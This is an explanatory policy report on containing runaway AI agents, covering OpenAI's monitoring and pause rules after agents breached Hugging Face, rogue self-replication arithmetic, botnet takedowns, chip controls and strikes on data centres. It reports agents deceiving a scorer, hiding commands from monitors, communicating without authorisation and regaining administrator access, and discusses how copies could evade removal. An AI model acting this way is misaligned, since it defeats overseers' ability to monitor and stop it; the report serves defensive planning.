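OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders must pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its software detecting a problem, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection.

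Under such a rule, responders would have had to pause the runs on 19 July by about 13:00, well before the agents read the stored secrets. It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June, because that alert was genuine and the staff on call didn't think it justified stopping the run. The rule would have helped only if they had distinguished a false alarm from a real event that seemed harmless.

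The rule covers only some of what OpenAI runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August, OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra model. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the inference being monitored.

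The monitoring relies on AI to read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board and their attempts to deceive the scorer, and had been on the internet for three days before the breach.

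However, OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and METR has not checked it. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the records that its monitors read. Monitoring will still miss some misconduct. OpenAI's pre-release tests similarly missed new kinds of failure in the long-running model that the company describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

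OpenAI also wants to depend less on people to act on alerts. It is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if alerted staff did not respond within a short time. It is also developing a tool that would let responders stop all evaluations of a given type, or all those using a given agent, across the company. Such a tool might have avoided some of the searching in July.

If shutdown were automatic, a false alarm could interrupt weeks of expensive work. OpenAI already accepted some disruption of this kind when, immediately after the incident, it paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code. It says meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays". Pausing a model that the public relies on, as in the June 2026 suspension of Claude models, affects far more people than pausing an internal test.

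The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Many organisations run agents on models that belong to someone else. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported. The advice includes keeping an emergency shutdown that can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. An organisation that rents a model can't switch it off, but it can cancel its agent's access key or block the connection, which leaves the agent without a model to choose its next action.

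The NCSC also recommends making each action traceable to a particular system or user. That would help identify the source of an action, which was harder to do at OpenAI because many research workloads shared one credential for the package server. The technology site DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants organisations to monitor their agents and prepare for incidents whatever safeguards the model already has. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

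### What can continue after a model stops

Cutting an agent off from its model may stop it only briefly. In July, OpenAI ran both the models and the harnesses, so ending a run stopped both. More often, a customer runs the harness and the developer only supplies the model's answers. If the developer refuses further requests, the harness can switch to another company's model, as Nguyen pointed out.

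Hugging Face's investigators made this kind of switch when they were analysing the attack. Commercial models' safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands, so the investigators finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. An agent's harness could switch models automatically in the same way, so the developer would need the help of whoever runs the harness to stop the agent for good.

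The other limit is that switching off a component, such as a model, a server or an account, doesn't necessarily stop the chain of events it has helped to set in motion. On 11 July, for example, the agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had ended every agent that evening, the program would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. The credentials and data it had already copied to a public page would have stayed there too.

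The agents also left software and other files behind at OpenAI. They had replaced a trusted piece of software on the package server with their own version, which would have run in any evaluation that loaded it later. OpenAI found no evidence that any evaluation loaded it. But on 19 July, agents using a different model in a separate evaluation found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping all the original agents on 13 July would not have prevented this, because the new agents needed only the leftover files.

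Behaviour can persist in a model as well. OpenAI installed a clean server on 6 July with none of the agents' old messages, but the agents had built another board by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and it later found that training had rewarded unauthorised communication between agents. Replacing the server did not remove that tendency because it was in the model's weights.

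The owner of each affected system therefore has to clean it up, which takes much longer than ending a run. A working copy of the model on an outsider's computer would be even harder to deal with, because the developer could not switch it off and might not know where it was.

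## Finding and removing copies that have spread to other computers

If copies of a model are running on computers that its developer doesn't control, someone has to find the owner of each machine and persuade them to shut the copy down. Nobody had to do this in July 2026, because the models never left OpenAI's machines. The evidence on how it might go comes from the hardware a model needs, simple arithmetic, and attempts to remove older kinds of self-spreading software.

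### The hardware that a copy needs

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who studies how governments could halt AI development, estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A model of that size needs eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each.

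Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which helps responders, but the chips elsewhere could still run many copies. If there were 10 million AI chips and 99% of them were in data centres on a government's list, the other 100,000 could run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight chips. Barnett adds that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

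A copy could also run inside a large data centre, on chips it rented like any other customer. The operator could cut that customer off in minutes, but would first have to work out which of its customers was the AI.

Splitting one model across many machines would make it even harder to find. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a network that keeps pieces of a model on scattered computers and replaces any piece it loses. The paper also describes running a model this way as difficult. The pieces have to exchange data for every word the model produces, and the internet is much slower than the connections inside a data centre. A large model therefore runs best on chips that are close together, and these clusters are easier to find than single machines.

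### METR's account of rogue replication

METR set out the idea of a self-sustaining population of AI agents in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), calling it "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system capable of this has to be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. It doesn't have to be able to steal its weights from its developer, because it may already have access to them, as an open-weight model does.

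METR was concerned that having many copies outside human control would make it hard to put a limit on the harm. The copies could spend money on making more copies, running faster, improving their own harness and possibly training more capable successors. Even crude attacks could do serious damage if enough copies carried them out.

METR returned to the subject in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, draws on that work to list four things a system would have to do to replicate: earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies, and adapt to security measures. The survey cites METR for the conclusion that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight. Its further claim that shutting down servers would become ineffective is too strong, because each shutdown would still stop one copy.

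The survey also argues that removal would favour the copies that hide best, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This would happen only if the copies differed from one another and passed their differences on. Exact copies of the same weights would differ only if they retrained themselves or changed their harnesses.

A later paper, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), points out that an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue covers its costs. The small open-weight model in Palisade's experiment runs on one chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour, so each copy would have to earn about $9,000 to $17,500 a year. At the same price per chip, a copy that needed eight chips would have to earn $70,000 to $140,000. An agent has no legal identity, which makes it hard to open a bank account, so *Self-Sovereign Agent* assumes that it would pay in cryptocurrency. Copies on hacked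 machines would pay no rent, but the owner of an expensive machine is likely to notice that someone else is using it.

If one copy runs out of money, the copies it has made can carry on, so responders can't count on a single bankruptcy or arrest to end the whole population. Even so, Air and colleagues expect AI agents that replicate on their own initiative to face more barriers than agents that people release deliberately.

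It is harder to judge how close AI systems are to doing all this. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a system would need to be able to complete tasks that take a person weeks. METR's tests may no longer show when a model reaches that threshold, because they become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

### How fast responders would have to work

If each copy makes r new copies a day and responders then remove a fraction d of the total, the number of copies changes by a factor of (1 + r)(1 − d) each day. The number falls only if d is greater than r/(1 + r). For example, if every two copies make one new copy a day (r = 0.5), responders have to remove more than a third of all copies every day for the number to fall.

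Small differences in d matter a lot near that threshold. With r at 0.5, the population still grows by 5% a day if 30% of copies are removed daily, doubling in about two weeks. Removing 40% a day would reduce 1,000 copies to one in about 66 days, and removing 50% would take 24 days.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows what r or d would be for a real system. Palisade's demonstration is a poor guide because nobody was trying to remove the copies. The value of r would also fall over time as the copies used up the chips they could rent or break into.

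Removing the last copy is a separate problem. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of being missed, responders have about a 37% chance of finding them all (0.999^1,000). To raise that to 95%, they would have to cut the chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000. If they missed one copy and stopped looking, it could grow back to 1,000 copies in 17 days at the same rate of replication.

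The result also depends on the assumption that each copy's chance of being missed is independent of the others'. If all the copies hide in the same way, responders can probably find them all once they learn to find one, but will probably miss many until then. If the copies use a thousand different hiding places, a few are likely to survive any search. Early action helps in both cases. With only four copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being missed, responders have a 96% chance of finding them all.

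### What happened to Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Mozi

The closest precedents are botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw Conficker used, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009.

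Conficker's weak point was the way its controllers reached the infected machines. Every day, each machine tried to contact 250 newly generated domains, and the controllers needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run internet domains formed a working group to register or block all the generated domains first. The group made small errors twice in March, and the controllers used those errors to install a version that generated 50,000 domains a day.

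By that November the group had more than 300 member organisations and was still blocking all 50,000 domain names, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Every month it sent updated lists to the operators of 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .de), and software checked that each name was blocked before the date the worm would use it.

The work depended on voluntary cooperation. According to SecurityWeek, the registries for country domains generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, and local laws sometimes hindered blocking. A review by ICANN (2010) covers nearly a year of containment. In 2011, police in several countries, working with the FBI, arrested members of a fraud ring connected with the worm.

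The group contained Conficker but did not eradicate it. The controllers lost the use of the botnet, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. Asghari and colleagues found that the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year, so it took about 18 months to halve. If responders removed copies of an AI system that slowly, the number of copies would still grow even if each one made only one new copy every two years.

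Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. Some internet providers may have decided that cleaning up a botnet that no one controlled wasn't worth the expense. The infected machines were still vulnerable, though. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, were also infected with Conficker.

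GameOver Zeus was harder to disconnect because its machines passed instructions to one another. Defenders tried to redirect its traffic to their own servers, and Asghari and colleagues describe the result as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown.

Mozi is the closest of the three to a self-sustaining population. It appeared in 2019 and infects devices such as routers and video recorders. Each infected device stores the program and passes it on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023, someone sent out a kill switch, a program that removed Mozi and took its place. Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities may have been responsible.

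Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen's *MoZombie* still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years after the kill switch, which observers had widely described as the end of Mozi. Earlier studies had found daily averages between 10,000 and 20,000. The studies used different methods, so the kill switch may have done more than these figures suggest, but it clearly didn't remove Mozi from every device. Mozi survived without anyone maintaining it because many devices never received a fix for the old flaws it exploits.

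### How an AI system would differ from a botnet

The hardware a large AI model needs should make it slower to replicate and faster to remove than the botnets were. Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer and Mozi on a home router, whereas a large model would keep several expensive chips busy. Far fewer computers could run it, and their owners have a reason to check what their machines are doing.

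An AI system would be harder to contain because it would have no controller. The Conficker group could neutralise millions of machines without cleaning any of them, because the machines did nothing new without instructions. A copy of an AI agent could decide for itself what to do next, so blocking a list of domains would not disable it. It might still need the internet, though, to earn money or pay for its server.

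An AI system might also adapt. Conficker changed when its developers rewrote it, and Mozi still relies on much the same set of flaws. A capable agent could notice that responders had learned to detect its copies and change how the remaining ones behaved. The fraction removed each day would then fall during the clean-up. No one has measured how well current systems can do this against determined responders.

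Organising quickly would also matter more. The Conficker group formed more than two months after the worm appeared, and an AI system that doubled its number of copies every two weeks would have about sixteen times as many after eight weeks.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran to test how American officials might respond. In each, 10 to 16 participants played members of the National Security Council. They learned of a massive cyberattack and then, a week later in the game, that AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems had caused it. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

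This is weak evidence that a real outbreak would be unstoppable, because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread worldwide. The exercises are more informative about preparation. Participants wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down the affected systems, and indicated that the United States had neither written one nor built the capabilities to carry it out. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners of private networks for information.

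### Preparations that would help ordinary means work

Limiting an agent's spending or the number of its copies can prevent an outbreak from starting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends both limits to organisations that deploy agents. It also warns that once copies had escaped, nobody could enforce a shutdown everywhere, because nobody has authority over all the systems involved. The limits would not restrict copies that had already escaped, so responders would need some control over the chips those copies run on.

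*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready the technology for such controls was. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means there are no working prototypes. The grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates.

| Measure | How it would help with dispersed copies | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Shows who bought chips and where they went | High |
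| Regular data-centre inspections | Confirms that the chips are still there | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as chip kill switches | Lets responders halt chips at a known site | High |
| Chips that report their location | Reveals chips that someone has moved | Low |
| Chips that enforce rules on their use | Could refuse work without permission | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Makes stolen weights hard to use elsewhere | Low |

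A measure can have high readiness even if governments haven't put it in place. Tracking shipments mainly requires cooperation from manufacturers and distributors. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. But a sales record shows only where a chip was delivered, not what it is running or whether the buyer has resold it.

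Identity checks on cloud customers would fill part of that gap. If a company requires proof of identity from anyone who rents a large number of chips, an agent without a legal identity has to steal an account or find a person to act for it. It could do either, but that would take time and leave evidence for investigators to follow. Such checks would work best if most users rented chips instead of owning them, and Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards cloud access for a similar reason. The checks would not stop an agent from running on hacked machines, and an agent could avoid them if even one large provider did not carry them out.

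The most powerful measure would be a chip that stops working without permission. Barnett proposes that new chips should have to securely prove their location to function, with no way to switch the requirement off. A licensing system could go further by requiring each chip's licence to be renewed regularly. Responders could then disable a chip without finding it, by refusing the renewal. Any copy of the AI running on that chip would stop when the old licence ran out, even if its weights were still on the disk.

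Such a system would take years to become useful, because the chips already in use would lack the feature and the technology is at the lowest level of readiness. It would also have to withstand attack by the AI it is meant to stop, and a fault in it could disable chips that businesses and public services rely on. For the next few years, responders would have to depend mainly on sales records, inspections and the cooperation of cloud companies.

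### Whether release could be reversed

Barnett rates the release of either a catastrophically dangerous model or an autonomous one as "almost impossible" to reverse. His broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves and models that people could modify to help build a model that would.

He argues that before a model is released, training has already spread copies of its weights across many chips and saved numerous checkpoints, so even an honest developer would struggle to prove to a rival government that it had deleted everything. OpenAI's late discovery of one more checkpoint in July fits his argument. He adds that if the weights get out, they can run on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If the model can also act autonomously, it may copy itself again and adapt when people try to shut it down.

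The argument that some copies would survive is most convincing for a model whose developer has published its weights. Thousands of people may download the weights, and some will keep them on drives that no network search can reach. Any of these people could start the model again, even if it could not copy itself. Neither a court order nor a military strike could remove every copy.

This argument is less convincing when a model has just escaped to a few machines. Barnett accepts that authorities might be able to stop the spread if only a limited group had the weights, though he thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. If responders noticed within hours, knew which machines the model had reached and had the owners' help, they would have a good chance of removing every copy. They could not be certain they had, so they would have to keep watching for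 more.

An irreversible release would not necessarily mean lasting catastrophe, either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, rate loss of control by severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They separate damaging events that can be contained from permanent ones such as human extinction. Their chart uses the same economic estimate for both scales, so it cannot represent a case like Conficker after 2009, which was almost impossible to remove but did little further damage. Barnett also writes that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

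The rating also depends on how many unmonitored chips there are. If most chips needed a licence, weights could survive on thousands of disks, but there would be almost no chips available to run them. Barnett intends his recommendations to preserve such options, but he warns that they may not last. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Those estimates are mostly about training, and an escaped model would not automatically need fewer chips to run. But if a later model with the same abilities could run on a single consumer chip, licensing the chips in data centres would no longer be enough.

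With those preparations, ordinary means could plausibly keep a dispersed system small if providers kept removing copies for years, but they could not guarantee that every copy was gone. Barnett doubts that military force could guarantee this either, since even an electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown of the global internet might leave some copies intact.

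## Striking or cutting power to data centres

Switching off a data centre's power stops everything that runs there, just as destroying it would, but is cheaper, quicker and reversible. Force is therefore useful only when the people who control the switch won't use it, or when someone is blocking access to it. Even then, force works only on machines the attacker has located.

### When force adds something

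If a rogue system is running in a known data centre and the owner agrees that it is dangerous, the owner's engineers can shut down its programs or cut the power, so a strike would cause damage without doing more to stop the system.

The owner of a data centre may refuse to shut it down, perhaps because that would cut off other customers or because the staff think the system is harmless. A government with the legal power can then order the utility to disconnect the site and network operators to stop carrying its traffic. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more, so losing the grid may not stop them at once. Police can go in and switch off the generators, or turn back the fuel trucks and wait for the fuel to run out.

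Armed guards would make it harder to cut a data centre's power, and so would a system that had taken control of the site's locks and generators. If police couldn't get in, the government might need soldiers, which would count as military-grade intervention. But the soldiers would only have to reach a switch, and no data centre can run for long without fuel and spare parts. A missile would be better only if every hour of delay did serious harm, for example because the system was copying itself over a connection that nobody could cut.

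A data centre abroad is no harder to deal with if the host government cooperates, because that government can take the same steps on its own territory. It may refuse, though, if it values the system or suspects that a rival has invented the danger. It may also have lost control of the area. Other governments can still stop exports of chips and spare parts, and ask their own companies to block the site's traffic and close its accounts. Force matters most when the host government does not act and these measures are too slow or too weak.

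A strike is possible only if someone knows where the system is running. If only one site is known, striking it early could help the system, because the strike might destroy records that would show investigators where other copies had gone.

### What a running system needs from people

A running AI system needs electricity, cooling, working chips, a network connection and repairs, and people provide all of them. Cutting off the cooling would make the chips overheat and shut down within minutes, whereas cutting off the supply of replacement chips would take months or years to have an effect.

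This control is greatest over large sites. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a data-centre complex that would need 5 gigawatts, more than the output of two Hoover Dams, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Nobody could hide a power supply of that size or quickly replace it. But a single server with eight chips needs only about 10 kilowatts, which a small generator can provide.

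People would lose this control over a system that could survive without human maintainers. RAND identified that ability in a May 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND expected the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" if enough people died in a pandemic.

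To maintain its own hardware, an AI system would need robots that can handle unfamiliar physical work. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, found that many problems remain in making general-purpose AI models for robots practical, but thought that a generally capable robot could plausibly appear in the near future. They also quote a suggestion that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looks increasingly feasible. On that evidence, robots might be able to replace faulty servers in a data centre by the early 2030s, within Suleyman's window. Keeping the system running indefinitely would be much harder, because robots would also have to run power stations and make new chips.

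But a system can resist shutdown long before it can do without people, as long as some people keep working for it. It could pay contractors who don't know who their client is, or persuade a government to protect it. RAND's condition is stricter because an AI that had killed everyone could no longer rely on human workers.

Control could also weaken as ordinary businesses adopt robots. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker might hijack many robots at once by exploiting a shared flaw. They add that if robots have taken over repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack. The same shortage would make it harder for people to take back a data centre's maintenance from machines.

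### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

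The strikes took offline two of the three zones (clusters of one or more data centres) in Amazon's UAE region. They also started fires that forced the authorities to cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage, according to Hindustan Times. Banking and payments were among the services that failed (Kahn, 2026).

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. More than six months later, on 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. AWS was still working on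 the other two UAE zones but gave no completion date, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

A strike can disable a data centre for much longer than a power cut that the owner could reverse the next day. It can also destroy data that is stored nowhere else.

Most of Amazon's customers had copies or made them in time. After the first damage in Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to move to other regions, and most did so before a second zone there failed in April. A rogue system could use a similar interval to move, though it would probably find this harder, because Amazon was helping its customers and nobody was trying to stop them. But an attacker who hits one site at a time gives the system a warning and a reason to leave the others.

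These were ordinary cloud sites. Hindustan Times notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and that they cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Destroying a 5-gigawatt complex would therefore waste at least $250 billion of equipment that a power cut would leave intact.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a well-known proposal for attacking AI data centres, aimed at rival governments rather than rogue systems. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

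Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tries to dominate the others by building a superintelligence first, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the system, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. They believe that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

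They set out five escalating steps. The last column of the table describes what each step could do to a system already out of control.

| Step | Use against a rival state's project | Use against a rogue system |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and entering their devices | May reveal where the system is running |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs; making chips fail more often | Slows improvement, but a finished model can keep running |
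| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power; deleting code | Stops a known site, but not copies elsewhere |
| Physical strike | Destroying data centres or their power plants | Does the same, for longer |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening the state's other assets | Puts pressure on a host government, not on the system |

Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary". They would prefer that states improve their cyberattacks, some of which leave few traces. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

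The methods of attack carry over to a rogue AI system better than the deterrence does. A threat works only if its target has something to lose and believes that backing down will save it. A system with copies elsewhere might lose little if one site were disabled, and a system that expected a strike would have a reason to spread sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like the nuclear deterrence it is based on, requires keeping dangerous AI capabilities in the hands of rational actors. They are concerned with extremist groups and rogue governments, but the condition is at least as hard to meet for an AI whose goals nobody understands.

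MAIM could still help indirectly by discouraging governments from starting the reckless projects most likely to produce such a system. It would help much less after one has escaped. The proposal itself warns that if even one powerful system escapes, people may be unable to regain control.

### Objections about detection, dispersal and escalation

Before attacking a project, a rival has to know that it has become dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what is running inside. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information.

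Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most of them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, which would help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. This reply is reasonable for a project that developers plan openly among themselves, but weaker when they lose control of an AI, because a spy who reads their messages learns only what they know. For a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

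The largest training runs still depend on big, visible sites, so a rival can hope to disrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may eventually need less centralisation and suggest that inspections would help then. But a finished model already needs far fewer chips to run than it needed for training, so attacks on the largest sites may stop a system from improving without shutting it down.

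A state could also put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction, raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars and leave the project open to sabotage while it was being built. That may not deter every state. UAE officials have suggested underground data centres since the Iranian strikes, according to Hindustan Times.

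The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war. The target state may not believe that the attacker will stop at one building, and if both have nuclear weapons, a misunderstanding could do more harm than the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on the steps of the escalation ladder and build data centres far from cities. Both would reduce the danger, but they depend on leaders trusting an agreement when they have the most reason to suspect each other.

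Leaders may also blame the wrong party. In the exercises run by Smith and colleagues, a week passed before the players learned the cause of the attack. A government that retaliated during that week could have struck a country that had nothing to do with it.

Other RAND researchers recommend reducing vulnerability instead of relying on it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. This would give rivals less to gain from a first strike. However, backup power and spare sites that protect a data centre from a foreign attack could also keep a rogue system running, unless the owner can reliably shut them all down.

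### At home, with consent and without it

How the law treats a strike on a data centre depends heavily on where the centre is and who has agreed to the strike. A government needs authority only under its domestic law to strike a site on its own territory. If a foreign company owns the site, it might sue for compensation, but the company's home state would have little ground for calling the strike an attack.

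A government can also use force on another state's territory with that state's valid consent, within the limits of that consent. This largely removes the risk of retaliation by the host. But a consenting host can usually cut the power itself, so it would need foreign forces only if it could not, for example because an armed group held the area.

A strike on a data centre in another country would normally be illegal without that country's consent. The United Nations Charter prohibits using force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. A state can also defend itself against an armed attack.

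It is unclear whether the right of self-defence would cover a strike against a rogue AI. Many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as an armed attack if it does comparable damage to a conventional one. But a rogue system acts for no state, and governments disagree about whether a victim may strike inside a country that doesn't direct the attacker but is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States has used this argument to justify strikes on armed groups in Syria, and other governments reject it. The case for self-defence would be weaker still if the system had not yet attacked anyone, because governments that accept striking first generally require an imminent threat.

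Even if the strike were lawful, the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including patients and bank customers who rely on services run from the same building. A strike may also involve more than two states. Iran hit sites in the UAE and Bahrain that belonged to an American company, although it was already at war with the United States. In peacetime, a similar strike would give both the host country and the owner's country a grievance.

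Open cyberattacks on power or cooling raise some of the same legal questions as strikes, especially if they cause physical damage. They are less likely to kill people and easier to stop partway, so a government acting without consent would have good reason to try them first.

### The problem of scale

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for measures that could work worldwide and analysed three in depth. He excluded strikes on power or computing infrastructure because, after what he describes as a cursory examination, he concluded that they would be difficult to scale that far. He excluded high-powered microwave weapons, which damage electronics with bursts of radiation, for the same reason. He also left out cutting power to data centres, which he classed as a more local measure.

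Vermeer's reasoning is convincing for the case he had in mind, a catastrophic system that has spread around the world or is about to. Even if an attacker destroyed every large data centre, the chips elsewhere might still run thousands of copies of the system. The attacker would also have to bomb dozens of countries, many of them friendly, and would destroy most of the computing power that defenders might want to use.

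Vermeer thinks the measures he left out are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy against various kinds of rogue AI. They could work against a system confined to a few known sites, but in that case a power cut would usually be enough. A strike would be worth its risks only if the sites were in a country whose government refused to act, and if it could destroy all of them before the system copied itself elsewhere.

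## Nuclear electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and AI sent against AI

Vermeer analysed three worldwide measures in depth: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice.

He assumes an extreme emergency in which the AI threatens to cause a catastrophe for people generally and to bring down the US government. He told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His paper sets out what would have to be true for each option to work.

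### How a nuclear pulse damages electronics

When a nuclear weapon explodes far above the ground, its radiation knocks electrons out of the air below, and the moving electrons produce a powerful burst of electromagnetic energy. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for American electricity companies, divides this burst into three pulses. According to EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, the first peaks within a few billionths of a second and can damage electronics. The second resembles a nearby lightning strike, and EPRI expects it to have no effect on the main power grid. The third can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines, much as a severe solar storm does.

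The first pulse matters most for stopping an AI, because it can damage the computers themselves. It induces a voltage in conductors, from power lines to the metal tracks on a circuit board. Vermeer uses a standard benchmark in which the field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre. At that peak, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable.

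A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the pulse's field to a tenth, so the same conductor inside it would pick up about 50 volts. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded because of how they are built. The chips that run the largest models could therefore survive a pulse that damaged the power lines and telephone cables outside.

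The field is also strong over only part of the area it reaches. A burst that produced the peak field would affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, the size of South Korea, would receive more than three-quarters of the peak. A burst that covered a wider area would produce a weaker field. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong field would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts.

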